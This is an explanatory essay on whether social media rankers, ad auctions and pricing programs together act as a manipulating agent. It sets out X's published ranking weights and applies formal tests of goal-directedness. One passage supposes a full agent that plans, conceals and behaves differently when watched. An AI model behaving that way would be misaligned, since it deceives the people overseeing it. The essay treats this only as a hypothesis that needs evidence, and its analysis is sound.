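# Can a network of algorithms without a mind act like an agent that manipulates people?

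## State the claim and fix which system it is about

Recommender systems choose which items each person sees on a social media feed, video site, news aggregator or online shop. They rank very large numbers of items by what they can infer about the person, mostly from past behaviour. Advertising auctions pick which advertisement fills a space on a page, and pricing programs set what a seller charges from day to day. Each of these programs is an optimiser, a process that reliably raises some measured quantity whether or not anything inside it represents that quantity. For a feed, the quantity is usually engagement, which means recorded user activity such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. For auctions and pricing programs, it is revenue or profit. Many firms run such programs at once, and together they form a diffuse system, in which the programs, the firms and their users all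 affect one another but nobody controls the whole.

Some people describe this diffuse system as an agent that quietly steers humanity. In everyday talk, the claim is that "the algorithm" wants people angry, has learned what keeps them scrolling, and is changing them to suit itself. Jarvis (2022) comes close to this claim in *Age of the machines*, an essay on two public talks about technology, when he recalls working for an online publisher whose traffic was "entirely at the will of the Facebook algorithm". The essay also quotes Frances Haugen, the data engineer who became a whistleblower against Facebook. Her account of how extreme material came to spread furthest does not involve such a will. She says the company did not set out to produce that result; it "made a whole bunch of individual choices for business reasons".

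Jarvis and Haugen explain much the same outcome in two ways. An agent description explains the whole system's behaviour by a goal the system pursues, while an incentive description explains it by the rewards each part receives. Choosing between them is hard when "the algorithm" has no fixed meaning, and even harder when "agent" has several meanings.

### Four readings of the claim

"The algorithm wants you angry" can be a figure of speech, like "the sea is angry today". The speaker may mean only that posts which draw furious replies rank higher in the feed. A speaker who means this can defend the claim by restating it literally and showing that it is true, without having to find a goal in the system. But we can't infer from it how the feed would behave next year under other conditions.

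The claim is stronger if the speaker means an as-if agent: a system whose behaviour a goal predicts well, whatever goes on inside it. For example, someone told that a river "is trying to reach the sea" can predict most of its course, though nothing in the water represents the sea. The prediction fails at the first deep hollow, where the water collects in a lake instead of climbing a low ridge with the coast just beyond. To support an as-if reading of a feed, someone has to state the goal in advance (say, "this system maximises watch time"), because an observer can always find a goal that fits past events but predicts nothing. They then have to derive predictions from the stated goal and check whether these are more accurate than predictions from more mundane descriptions, such as "each firm copies what its rival did last quarter".

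Besides being predictable, a working agent would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. From here on, "agent" alone has this sense. The adaptation test is to change how a system's actions affect the world, let the system adjust, and see whether its behaviour follows the change. A river fails because it runs downhill wherever that leads. A rat in a maze passes because it changes its route after the experimenter moves the food. For a feed, the test is whether it would, given time, stop showing angry posts if they started to drive people off the platform instead of holding them there. The time allowed matters because it can change which system is being tested. A program that keeps showing angry posts for the rest of the afternoon may stop within a month, after engineers have retrained it, and in that case the system that passed includes the engineers.

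On the last reading, the one that makes the claim frightening, the system is a full agent that plans and conceals, as a swindler does. The evidence would have to show that the system gives up something now for a later gain, that it has some model of the people who might stop it, and that it behaves differently when they are watching. The word "quietly" in "quietly steers humanity" belongs to this reading, because acting quietly means keeping something from somebody. A firm's secrecy about its code is weak evidence for this reading, because the firm's employees do the concealing. For example, X, formerly Twitter, withholds the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports the company's reason, which is that bad actors would use the information to get round the rules.

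Evidence for one reading does not establish the next. Showing that "maximises engagement" predicts a feed's output justifies the as-if reading. Calling the feed an agent also requires running the adaptation test, and calling it a schemer requires still more evidence.

### How a feed works

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in which Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok usually build their feeds. A procedure that takes little compute first retrieves candidate items. A model that takes more compute then ranks them, and a final pass reorders them to meet secondary aims such as variety between neighbouring items. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, scoring narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50, and 35 reach the user.

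The program that scores the items and orders the feed is the ranker. Its core is a weighted sum:

score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability that this user takes it)

The probabilities come from a machine-learned model that estimates how likely a given user is to like, reply to, or complain about a given post. The weights are numbers that the platform's staff set.

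Suppose, for illustration, that the sum weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a report to the moderators at −50. The model predicts that a certain user will like post A with probability 0.10, reply to it with probability 0.005 and never report it. For post B, the predicted probabilities are 0.04 for a like, 0.03 for a reply and 0.001 for a report.

- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.005) − (50 × 0) = 0.15
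- Post B: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.03) − (50 × 0.001) = 0.29

Post B ranks first because the reply term outweighs both the risk of a complaint about post B and the user being two and a half times as likely to like post A. Post A might be a friend's holiday photograph and post B a quarrel about immigration, but the sum doesn't include what the posts are about. With the other numbers unchanged, post A ranks first whenever the reply weight is below 4.4, so an employee can reverse the order by changing that one number, without changing the model.

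The sum has no term for the user's mood tomorrow, what the user will believe in a year, or how readily the user will reply to such posts after seeing a hundred of them. A ranker that scores only the immediate result is myopic. Suppose that a month of posts like B makes a person quicker to reply in anger. Replies would go up, and later scores with them, so there is an incentive to make people quick-tempered. Here, a behaviour has an "incentive" if it would raise the quantity that the system optimises, even if the system never learns the behaviour. A myopic ranker gives no weight to a gain that arrives next month, though it may learn the behaviour for other reasons. Whether a ranker is myopic has to be checked for each platform. Lazar and colleagues describe the recommenders on large platforms as built on deep reinforcement learning, a family of methods that can count later rewards too.

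### The weights X has published

Twitter released a large part of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the engagement formula the most important item in the release and the first that a major social media platform had published. He noted that staff adjusted the formula's weights so often that they kept them outside the code, so Twitter had to publish them in a separate file. Twitter had already updated that file once by the time he wrote. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing found the released code authentic but heavily redacted.

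Those weights are out of date, though people still quote them. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, or 27 times as much, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a reading of the code. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75, and a report roughly −369, according to the newsletter helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

The current figures date from 13 August 2026, the date given in ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). The positive weights below come from Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), which reports Business Insider's reading of the source code. The negative weights come from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*.

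| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Multiple of a like |
|---|---|---|
| Share by copying the post's link | 20 | 40 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Block the author | −31 | −62 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43 | −86 |
| Mute the author | −59 | −118 |
| Report the post | −234 | −468 |

JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. The last row therefore doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, which is a common misreading. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. If the model gives a user a one-in-ten-thousand chance of reporting a post, the report term subtracts about 0.023, while a one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05.

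The ranker predicts about sixty actions, sums the weighted predictions, and then adjusts the score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. One little-seen post by an author with few followers may be moved up to around fifteenth place, and a further step spreads similar posts apart. xAI's *X algorithm*, which accompanied an earlier release of the code, says the company has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, and a single large model does now make the predictions. But people still wrote the weights and the adjustments, and some of those adjustments lower predicted engagement to add variety. "It maximises engagement" is therefore a simplification even when it describes only the ranker.

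ETV Bharat reports that outside researchers trained and ran X's scoring system before the release, which is good evidence that the published code works. This does not establish that the live feed uses the weights in the table today, an objection several readers raised in the comments under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The weights are also specific to X, although weighted sums are common across the industry.

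### Five loops, from fast to slow

The ranker sits inside slower processes that alter it, and much of the trouble with "the algorithm" comes from treating them all as one system. Five of these processes matter, and each is a loop in which the results of one round shape the next.

Ranking is the fastest. A user opens the app, the ranker scores the candidates using the weighted sum that staff fixed beforehand, the user reacts, and the reactions enter the next request as recent history. On X this takes moments, although for three minutes a refresh can reuse scores the system has already computed. No manager takes part in an individual ranking, and none could, given the volume.

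Next, the platform logs what users did with the posts they saw, and engineers retrain the prediction model on the logs. Lazar and colleagues write that a platform's owner has to mediate most of what users do, so that every click, pause and share becomes training data. The target also changes at this step, because an ordinary prediction model is scored on accuracy. Correctly predicting that a user will ignore a post counts as much as correctly predicting a reply. Engagement enters only later, when the weights turn predictions into a ranking. Staff choose which actions the model predicts, but it learns its patterns from users, who choose no metric and may not know that they are training it. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan considers the data much more important than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike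 than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

Managers matter most in product experiments. A platform shows a changed ranker or a new feature to some of its users, compares them with everyone else on a chosen measure, and keeps the change if the measure improves. This is a selection loop, a slower process that keeps or drops rankers, features or whole firms according to a measured result. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how people steer it. Designers name a bad outcome they have noticed, such as clickbait, and build a way to measure it, often a model that learns from human labels. Then they adjust the system, for instance by tracking the measure at the top level and preferring to launch changes that improve it. People choose the measure, but their choice can have bad effects that nobody intended. The paper gives the example of a platform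 that moves from clicks to time spent in the app, which may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

A study led by Ziv Epstein of MIT and Michael Bernstein of Stanford, as summarised in Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026), examined the X feeds of 715 American users recruited in the autumn of 2024. Users tended to like posts that matched their values and reply to posts that violated them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X gave them up to 27 times the weight of a like. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that this was out of date. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), he said that staff had known angry replies were spreading such posts, and that in July 2026 they had given the reply term a "15x boost" for posts by friends. According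 to JOPR, the boost in the published code is smaller, adding 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which makes the term four times as large. Presumably friends' posts then push strangers' bait down the page. Bier claimed a tenfold reduction in bait, but no published figures let an outsider confirm it, and Engadget's writer saw no such improvement in their own feed. The size of the effect matters less here than the fact that people noticed a side effect of a weight and changed the formula.

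Outside the company, creators and advertisers adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. Early recommenders that ranked by expected clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles, as Stray and colleagues recount. Advice on posting is now more exact. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) tells businesses to space out their announcements, because the ranker marks down repeated posts from one account, and to gather their employees' reactions within the first ten minutes. Hutchinson's article on the August weights is also a guide to posting. Such advice is evidence that people try to fit the ranking, but not of how often they succeed. Advertisers can also influence the order more directly, because on X a separate program can reorder ordinary posts after ranking so that advertisements sit beside suitable material. Each creator or advertiser picks their own metric, such as reach, sales or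 votes. Platform managers don't set these metrics, but they change what the ranking rewards whenever they change a weight. The managers who then adapt their posts don't work for the platform.

The slowest loop is the survival of firms, which runs over years. Lazar and colleagues describe an advantage to size: more users yield more data, which improves the recommendations, which attract more users. A platform that falls behind may shrink or close. The metric at this level emerges from what users, advertisers, investors and regulators will tolerate. No one chooses it, and managers work inside the firms that survive or fail. Some writers go as far as calling corporations and markets superintelligences. However, there is little evidence of strong selection at this level, and writers usually offer anecdotes instead. Jarvis, for example, recalls that his employer's traffic rose and fell with Facebook's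 ranking, that he lost his job in 2016, and that the site closed in 2018. This is one man's recollection of one publisher, which may have had other troubles and which supplied posts rather than running a platform. It gives no reason to think that platforms fail when they pursue engagement too gently. There have also been only a few large platforms over about twenty years, which leaves few rounds for selection to operate.

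Advertising auctions and pricing programs have roughly the same five loops, with bids or prices in place of posts. In every case, only ranking and retraining could be called a network of algorithms without a mind, and even there people chose the weights and the training data. The other three loops, which are experiments, creators' adaptation and the survival of firms, all depend on people's decisions. Anyone who calls the whole arrangement an agent is therefore describing a collective agent, a group whose joint behaviour is well predicted by treating it as one agent with one goal. That claim is legitimate, but it needs evidence about the group.

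### When one word covers all five

The commonest error at this stage is to let "the algorithm" mean one loop in the premise and all five in the conclusion. Laid out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The algorithm maximises engagement.
2. Over ten years the algorithm has changed what people write, read and argue about.
3. So something that maximises engagement has spent ten years changing people.

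The first line is roughly true of a ranker. The second, to the extent that it is true, describes all five loops together, including their engineers, managers, advertisers and several billion users. The third line mixes up the two, treating the ranker's single-mindedness and the whole system's reach as if they belonged to the same thing. Describing the loops separately avoids this mistake. Rankers put posts with high predicted engagement first, creators saw what did well and made more of it, and managers kept the changes that raised their chosen measure. This version may describe just as much harm as the original, but it doesn't include a goal belonging to the whole system, which would need a separate argument. Even the causal claims need care, since Lazar and colleagues judge the evidence that recommenders cause the problems of online debate to be mixed.

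Quantities do not carry over from one loop to another either. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. The effect on reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, because reach depends on how users respond and on how the system then responds to them. Narayanan warned that it was completely wrong to conclude from the code that subscribers reached two to four times as many people. Only an experiment inside the company could measure the gain.

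Sceptics make the same mistake in the other direction. They argue that talk of an agent is superstition because the ranker is a weighted sum and a sum has no desires. Both premises are correct, but they apply only to ranking. Bier's account of July 2026 shows why it matters where we draw the system's boundary. If "the algorithm" is the ranker alone, its behaviour changed because staff edited a coefficient. If it also includes the people who watch the ranker's results and rewrite its weights, the system changed its own behaviour in response to consequences, which is at least the kind of change the adaptation test is meant to detect. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they support different conclusions about agency.

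The rest of the judgement depends on keeping the system's boundary fixed. The first question is whether a single optimiser, such as one ranker with its training, has a goal in the working sense. If some do, the next is whether many of them act as one. Pricing programs are a good test, because separate sellers' algorithms might coordinate without ever communicating. The third question is whether the system has something like a motive, in that it would gain by changing people rather than merely predicting them. What these systems have been shown to do to people is a separate question, since a system may not act on an incentive and may cause harm without one. These questions need answers before deciding whether the effects amount to manipulation, who is responsible for them, and whether the word "agent" adds anything to a description of the system's incentives.

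## Test whether a single optimiser has a goal

It is easiest to look for a goal in a single optimiser, because we can say exactly what it consists of. We consider one platform's ranker, first with its prediction model and weights held fixed, and then together with the retraining and product experiments that change it. Researchers have proposed several tests for goals in such systems. Most judge a system by its behaviour, but researchers disagree about how much behaviour can prove.

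### The intentional stance

Many of these tests develop an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict from the laws of physics and the thing's material. In the design stance, we predict from what its makers built it to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. If the intentional stance lets us predict a system well, the system is what we have called an as-if agent, and for Dennett that is enough for it to have a goal.

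*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with a stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Newton's laws predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical rule "start heating when the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the setting". The intentional stance is clearly better for AlphaGo, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts strong moves, whereas a mechanical description of its network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

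The design stance explains a ranker at least as well as the intentional stance does. As with AlphaGo, the ranker's prediction model is a huge list of numbers, and "it puts first whatever this person will react to" is a much shorter description. But the weighted sum that engineers wrote is also short, just one line, and it gives the exact scores once the model has supplied the probabilities. Orseau and colleagues leave the design stance out of their comparison.

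The usual objection to Dennett's test is that it is too easy to pass, since any behaviour fits some goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. If we assume its goal is to keep the room at 20°C, our predictions will never be wrong. The paper adds a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. Anything a system does is consistent with it valuing every outcome equally, because it would then have no reason to prefer one action to another.

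A defender of Dennett can answer that the intentional stance has to be useful, and that ascribing a goal adds nothing to the description "this thermostat always outputs 20°C". *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency as at least good evidence that the agency is real. But ascribing a goal is useful only compared with some other description, so the test has to specify that description.

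### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis states directly which output follows which input. An "agent" hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will take the best action for reaching it, apart from some rate of error. The observer starts with even odds, works out how probable each hypothesis makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

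P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The agent side averages over many possible goals, and the other side averages over many possible rules. The team tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the result favoured the agent side by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the result favoured the agent side by almost 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all outweighed the detours. When the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explained its path better than the apparent goal of avoiding walls.

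The same calculation works for a product team. Suppose a team runs 20 experiments, each comparing two versions of a feed, and keeps the version with more clicks in 19 of them. If the team pursues clicks with a 5% error rate, as the agent hypothesis assumes, the probability of this log is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.019. If the team is a device that tosses a coin, the probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The odds are therefore about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the agent hypothesis. Choosing the 5% after seeing the log could bias this result, so Orseau and colleagues average over all possible error rates. Here that gives a probability of 1/420 and cuts the odds to about 2,500 to 1, which still clearly favours the agent hypothesis.

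A coin is a weak alternative to test against, though. A stronger one is a device that follows the fixed rule "keep the version with the higher number in the clicks column" and also errs 5% of the time. The log has a probability of 0.019 under this hypothesis too, so the odds are even. Another thousand experiments of the same kind would leave them even, because the two hypotheses predict the same choice every time. An observer could then favour one only because of prior beliefs, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their verdict depends partly on the observer's background knowledge.

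We need an experiment in which the rule and a team that wants clicks would choose differently, and we would learn more from it than from the previous twenty. Suppose a bug counts every click twice in one version, and everybody on the team knows it. The rule keeps the version with the inflated number, whereas a team that wants clicks would correct the figures before choosing.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two general objections to the comparison of agents and devices. First, if a system has very few possible actions, a plain description of its behaviour is already so short that naming a goal cannot shorten it. The product team, with its choice of two versions, is close to this case. Second, the comparison covers only what a system actually did. It may count a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe as an agent, because the rock behaves just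 like something that aims to stop the water. A record of the rock's past behaviour does not show that it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### The causal definition

Kenton and colleagues therefore look at what a system would do if things were different. The working definition of an agent and the adaptation test both come from their paper. A system passes the test only if its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, would change. A careless version of the test would count too many systems as agents.

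The definition uses a causal model with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables take a value on each occasion, such as which way an animal turns. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on the ordinary variables that cause it. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are, in the same order, the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds on where the cheese lies.

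Going right gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.30. If the experimenter changes the cheese's mechanism so that the probability of its being on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1, these two results swap, and a mouse that is after cheese starts going left. It should also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, because setting off to the left is then more likely to take it to the right-hand square.

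The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so the experimenter makes the change on every trial, lets the mouse learn, and observes its behaviour once that has settled. Secretly moving the cheese on one later trial would not test whether the mouse has a goal, since even a perfectly rational mouse would go the wrong way.

Two further checks establish what the mouse's goal is and whether its behaviour is a decision. In the first, the experimenter arranges things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which means that its position was only a means to something else. If a system keeps adjusting to changes in a variable even after that variable's own effects have been cut off, the variable is a goal. In the second check, the experimenter makes the mouse end up in the same place whatever it chooses. If its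 behaviour is a decision, its rule should now stop changing with the cheese's location. If the rule kept changing, something other than the consequences of the choice would be driving it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation and that the experimenter can set every mechanism. No one can set how millions of people react to a post, so the proof doesn't apply to a real platform, though the method can still guide small experiments and thought experiments there.

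The paper then asks whether a thermostat is an agent. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy a program has learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training ends and the policy is frozen, but the training process that produced it is. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

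### A frozen ranker and the loops around it

In the earlier illustration, the quarrel (post B) outscored the holiday photograph (post A) by 0.29 to 0.15 because of its reply term. If people tire of quarrels and the true chance of a reply to post B drops from 0.03 to 0.005, a ranker with accurate predictions would score post B at 0.04 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.04 and place it below post A. A frozen ranker would still predict 0.03, so it would score post B at 0.29 and put it first.

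Real rankers take in each user's recent history, so a frozen ranker may predict fewer replies from someone who has lately stopped replying. But its rule for turning history into scores has not changed, just as a thermostat's rule doesn't change when the room gets cold. The history also helps only with changes that it records and that the ranker learned to recognise in training.

When engineers retrain the model on new logs, its estimate for post B falls to 0.005 and post A moves to the top, so the ranker and its retraining together pass the adaptation test. They also pass the check that cuts actions off from their effects, because if people replied equally often whatever the feed showed them, the reply term would add the same amount to both posts, and no change in the overall reply rate could alter their order.

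The optimiser has passed the test for a narrow goal, maximising the weighted sum. Suppose instead that quarrels draw as many replies as ever, but readers who see a lot of them leave the platform after a month. Retraining would not change the ranking, because the predictions were already right. The weights have to change, and that requires someone to run an experiment that measures return visits. If a version with a low enough reply weight keeps more readers and the managers adopt it, post A goes to the top.

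| System | People stop replying to quarrels | Quarrels draw replies, but readers leave after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen ranker | Quarrel stays first | Quarrel stays first |
| Ranker with retraining | Photograph moves up | Quarrel stays first |
| Ranker with retraining and experiments on return visits | Photograph moves up | Photograph moves up, if the experiment lasts long enough |

The condition in the last cell matters because a two-week experiment would miss readers who leave after a month, and managers who relied on it would keep the quarrels. So the period over which people measure results is part of the goal that the whole loop pursues. The loop also adapts only because managers act on what they see. X's boost to replies between friends in July 2026 looks like an example, although it is a single episode, reported by the company itself.

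Pricing programs can differ in the same way. One that adds 20% to cost will charge the same price however buyers react. Another might estimate every night how strongly sales fall as the price rises, and then set the most profitable price. If buyers become more sensitive to price, the second program lowers its price and the first does not. Both may have charged the same price until then, so we could not have told them apart from their past prices.

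### Degrees of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prefer a matter of degree, since on Dennett's view it can be more or less useful to treat something as an agent. To use their measure, we name a goal and work out how a system pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, assuming nothing else about it. We then take the level that best predicts the real system and compare it with chance:

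score = average log-probability of the system's choices under the best-fitting goal-seeker − average log-probability under random choice

In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting goal-seeker also succeeds 80% of the time, so the first term, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

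The product team that kept the better version in 19 of 20 experiments scores 0.49 per experiment. Over 20 experiments this adds up to 9.9, and undoing the logarithm gives the same odds as before, about 20,000 to 1. The score measures evidence against chance, but it still can't distinguish the team from the fixed rule "keep the higher number", which also scores 0.49.

Even so, some of its properties help with claims about feeds. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so a ranker gets no credit for outcomes that merely happened while it was running. Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence of pursuing it. In a small simulated grid, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area step by step, and the score of the best policy for reaching it fell each time. If almost any stream of posts would keep people on their phones, a feed that does so gives little evidence that this is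 its goal. However, the score does not show whether a system raises or lowers a quantity. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, so anyone using the measure has to check the direction separately.

One of the paper's theorems is that if a system can influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. Someone who suspects that a feed is shaping people's opinions for next year can therefore look for signs in how it affects them this week, provided the measurements cover every route by which it could influence those later opinions.

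The measure's main weakness is that the score depends on which measurements we pick. If we let the "goal" be the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, which brings back the problem of the broken thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring outcomes. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the same environment, which a platform can do but an outsider with only logs usually can't. The score applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. The paper suggests that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from accidental ones, but leaves this for later work.

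### Tests published in 2026

Recent tests mostly concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can also carry out tasks step by step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one such model find its way through grid mazes to a goal square. Mirroring or rotating the maze did not significantly change its performance. In one set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

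This is close to an adaptation test on a single object. When the key stopped being useful, the model's behaviour changed, but not completely. The 17% may reflect a habit left over from training, since keys usually matter in puzzles, though an observer who saw only that figure might conclude that the model wanted keys. A feed that kept promoting quarrels after they had stopped being useful would raise the same doubt.

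The experiment also qualifies the conclusion about frozen policies. The model's parameters were the same in every maze, but it received each maze as text that showed whether there was a door. A frozen system can adapt to a change if its input shows the change and it has learned how to use that information. A feed ranker receives the user's history, which may reflect a change late or not at all.

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model with probes, small programs trained to read information from its internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and found that the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such evidence helps because behaviour alone cannot show whether a system that fails to reach a goal lacks the goal or has the goal but a bad map. A ranker's weights are already written down, so a probe would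 be most useful for testing whether the prediction model encodes how users will change after seeing a post, since the weighted sum has no term for that.

Researchers looking for a goal inside a system should not assume that it is stored in one place. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds evidence that language models maintain a goal by recomputing it from the text so far, instead of carrying a stored copy forward. The paper also warns that two systems can behave identically while only one has the capacity being tested for.

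*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) instead scores only behaviour, so that auditors and regulators can test systems that they are not allowed to look inside. On its scale for purpose, a system at P0 only reacts. At P1 it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, at P2 it keeps the goal for a short time, and at P3 it keeps it through distractions. This scale makes sense for a chatbot, which a user can talk out of a task, but it would be misleading for a ranker. No post can change the weights in a ranker's formula, so the ranker would appear to keep a goal through any distraction, for the same reason that the broken thermostat does.

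*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Chai and Railton see very little agency in a motion-sensitive light switch and rather more in a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. A frozen ranker represents the user, gives each post an expected value and selects some of them. It learns nothing until someone retrains it, it need not plan, and staff set its weights. The list includes no way to score each capacity, but it shows that a system can be strong on prediction and selection while lacking most of what a schemer would need.

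### Does it really have a goal?

Abel and colleagues doubt that any test could show whether a system, taken by itself, has a goal. They take four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that we can check each condition only after making a choice of our own, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

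The boundary is the clearest case. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what they are doing with it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which identifies two agents in a detailed model of a common learning system but one in a coarser model. For goals, we need a principle that excludes the broken thermostat's "goal". For adaptation, we have to decide which changes in behaviour count, as we did above when we treated a frozen ranker's response to a user's history as the result of a fixed rule.

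MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton and colleagues with another example. The mouse's situation can be drawn with or without its mechanism variables. The causal structure is essentially the same in both drawings, but the procedure finds an agent only when the mechanism variables are included. Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is stronger than their argument needs. Speed also depends on a frame, but if two people agree on the frame and report different speeds, they can't both be right. Similarly, once we fix the boundary, the outcome and the time allowed, it is a matter of fact whether a ranker retrained every night adjusts to a change in what people reply to. Their argument is philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. They leave open how to choose between frames,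 suggesting only, following Dennett, that we prefer frames that predict or explain well.

Where we draw the system's boundary often depends on why we are asking. Someone who wants to know what a feed will show this evening can draw it around the frozen ranker and treat that as a device. A regulator who bans one way of promoting angry posts and wants to know whether the platform will find another has to include the staff and their experiments. The two may give opposite answers to "does the algorithm have a goal?" while agreeing on all the facts.

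Passing the adaptation test does not show whether anything inside the system represents the goal. A team that always drops the version with the lower number would follow changes in public taste even if nobody on the team knew what the number measured. Whether the goal is represented hardly matters for predicting what the loop will do next year, but it matters a great deal for the claim that a system plans and conceals, because that requires some model of the people watching.

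## Test whether many optimisers act as one

A ranker together with its retraining process can pass the adaptation test, but the claim that something steers humanity is about many platforms, auctions, creators and advertisers at once. A group of agents is not automatically an agent itself. For example, two chess players are both agents, but you would predict their game poorly if you treated them as one player with one goal.

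The main philosophical account of when a group counts as one agent concerns how the group forms its judgements. A newer standard from computer science concerns whether we can predict what the group does by treating it as one agent.

### The discursive dilemma

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent in its own right if it has aims, beliefs about the world, and a way of making decisions based on them. A group that forms its beliefs by majority vote can end up with inconsistent beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

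Suppose a platform launches a new ranker only if it raises watch time (P) and does not raise complaints (Q). Three managers vote.

| | P: watch time rises | Q: complaints do not rise | P and Q: launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

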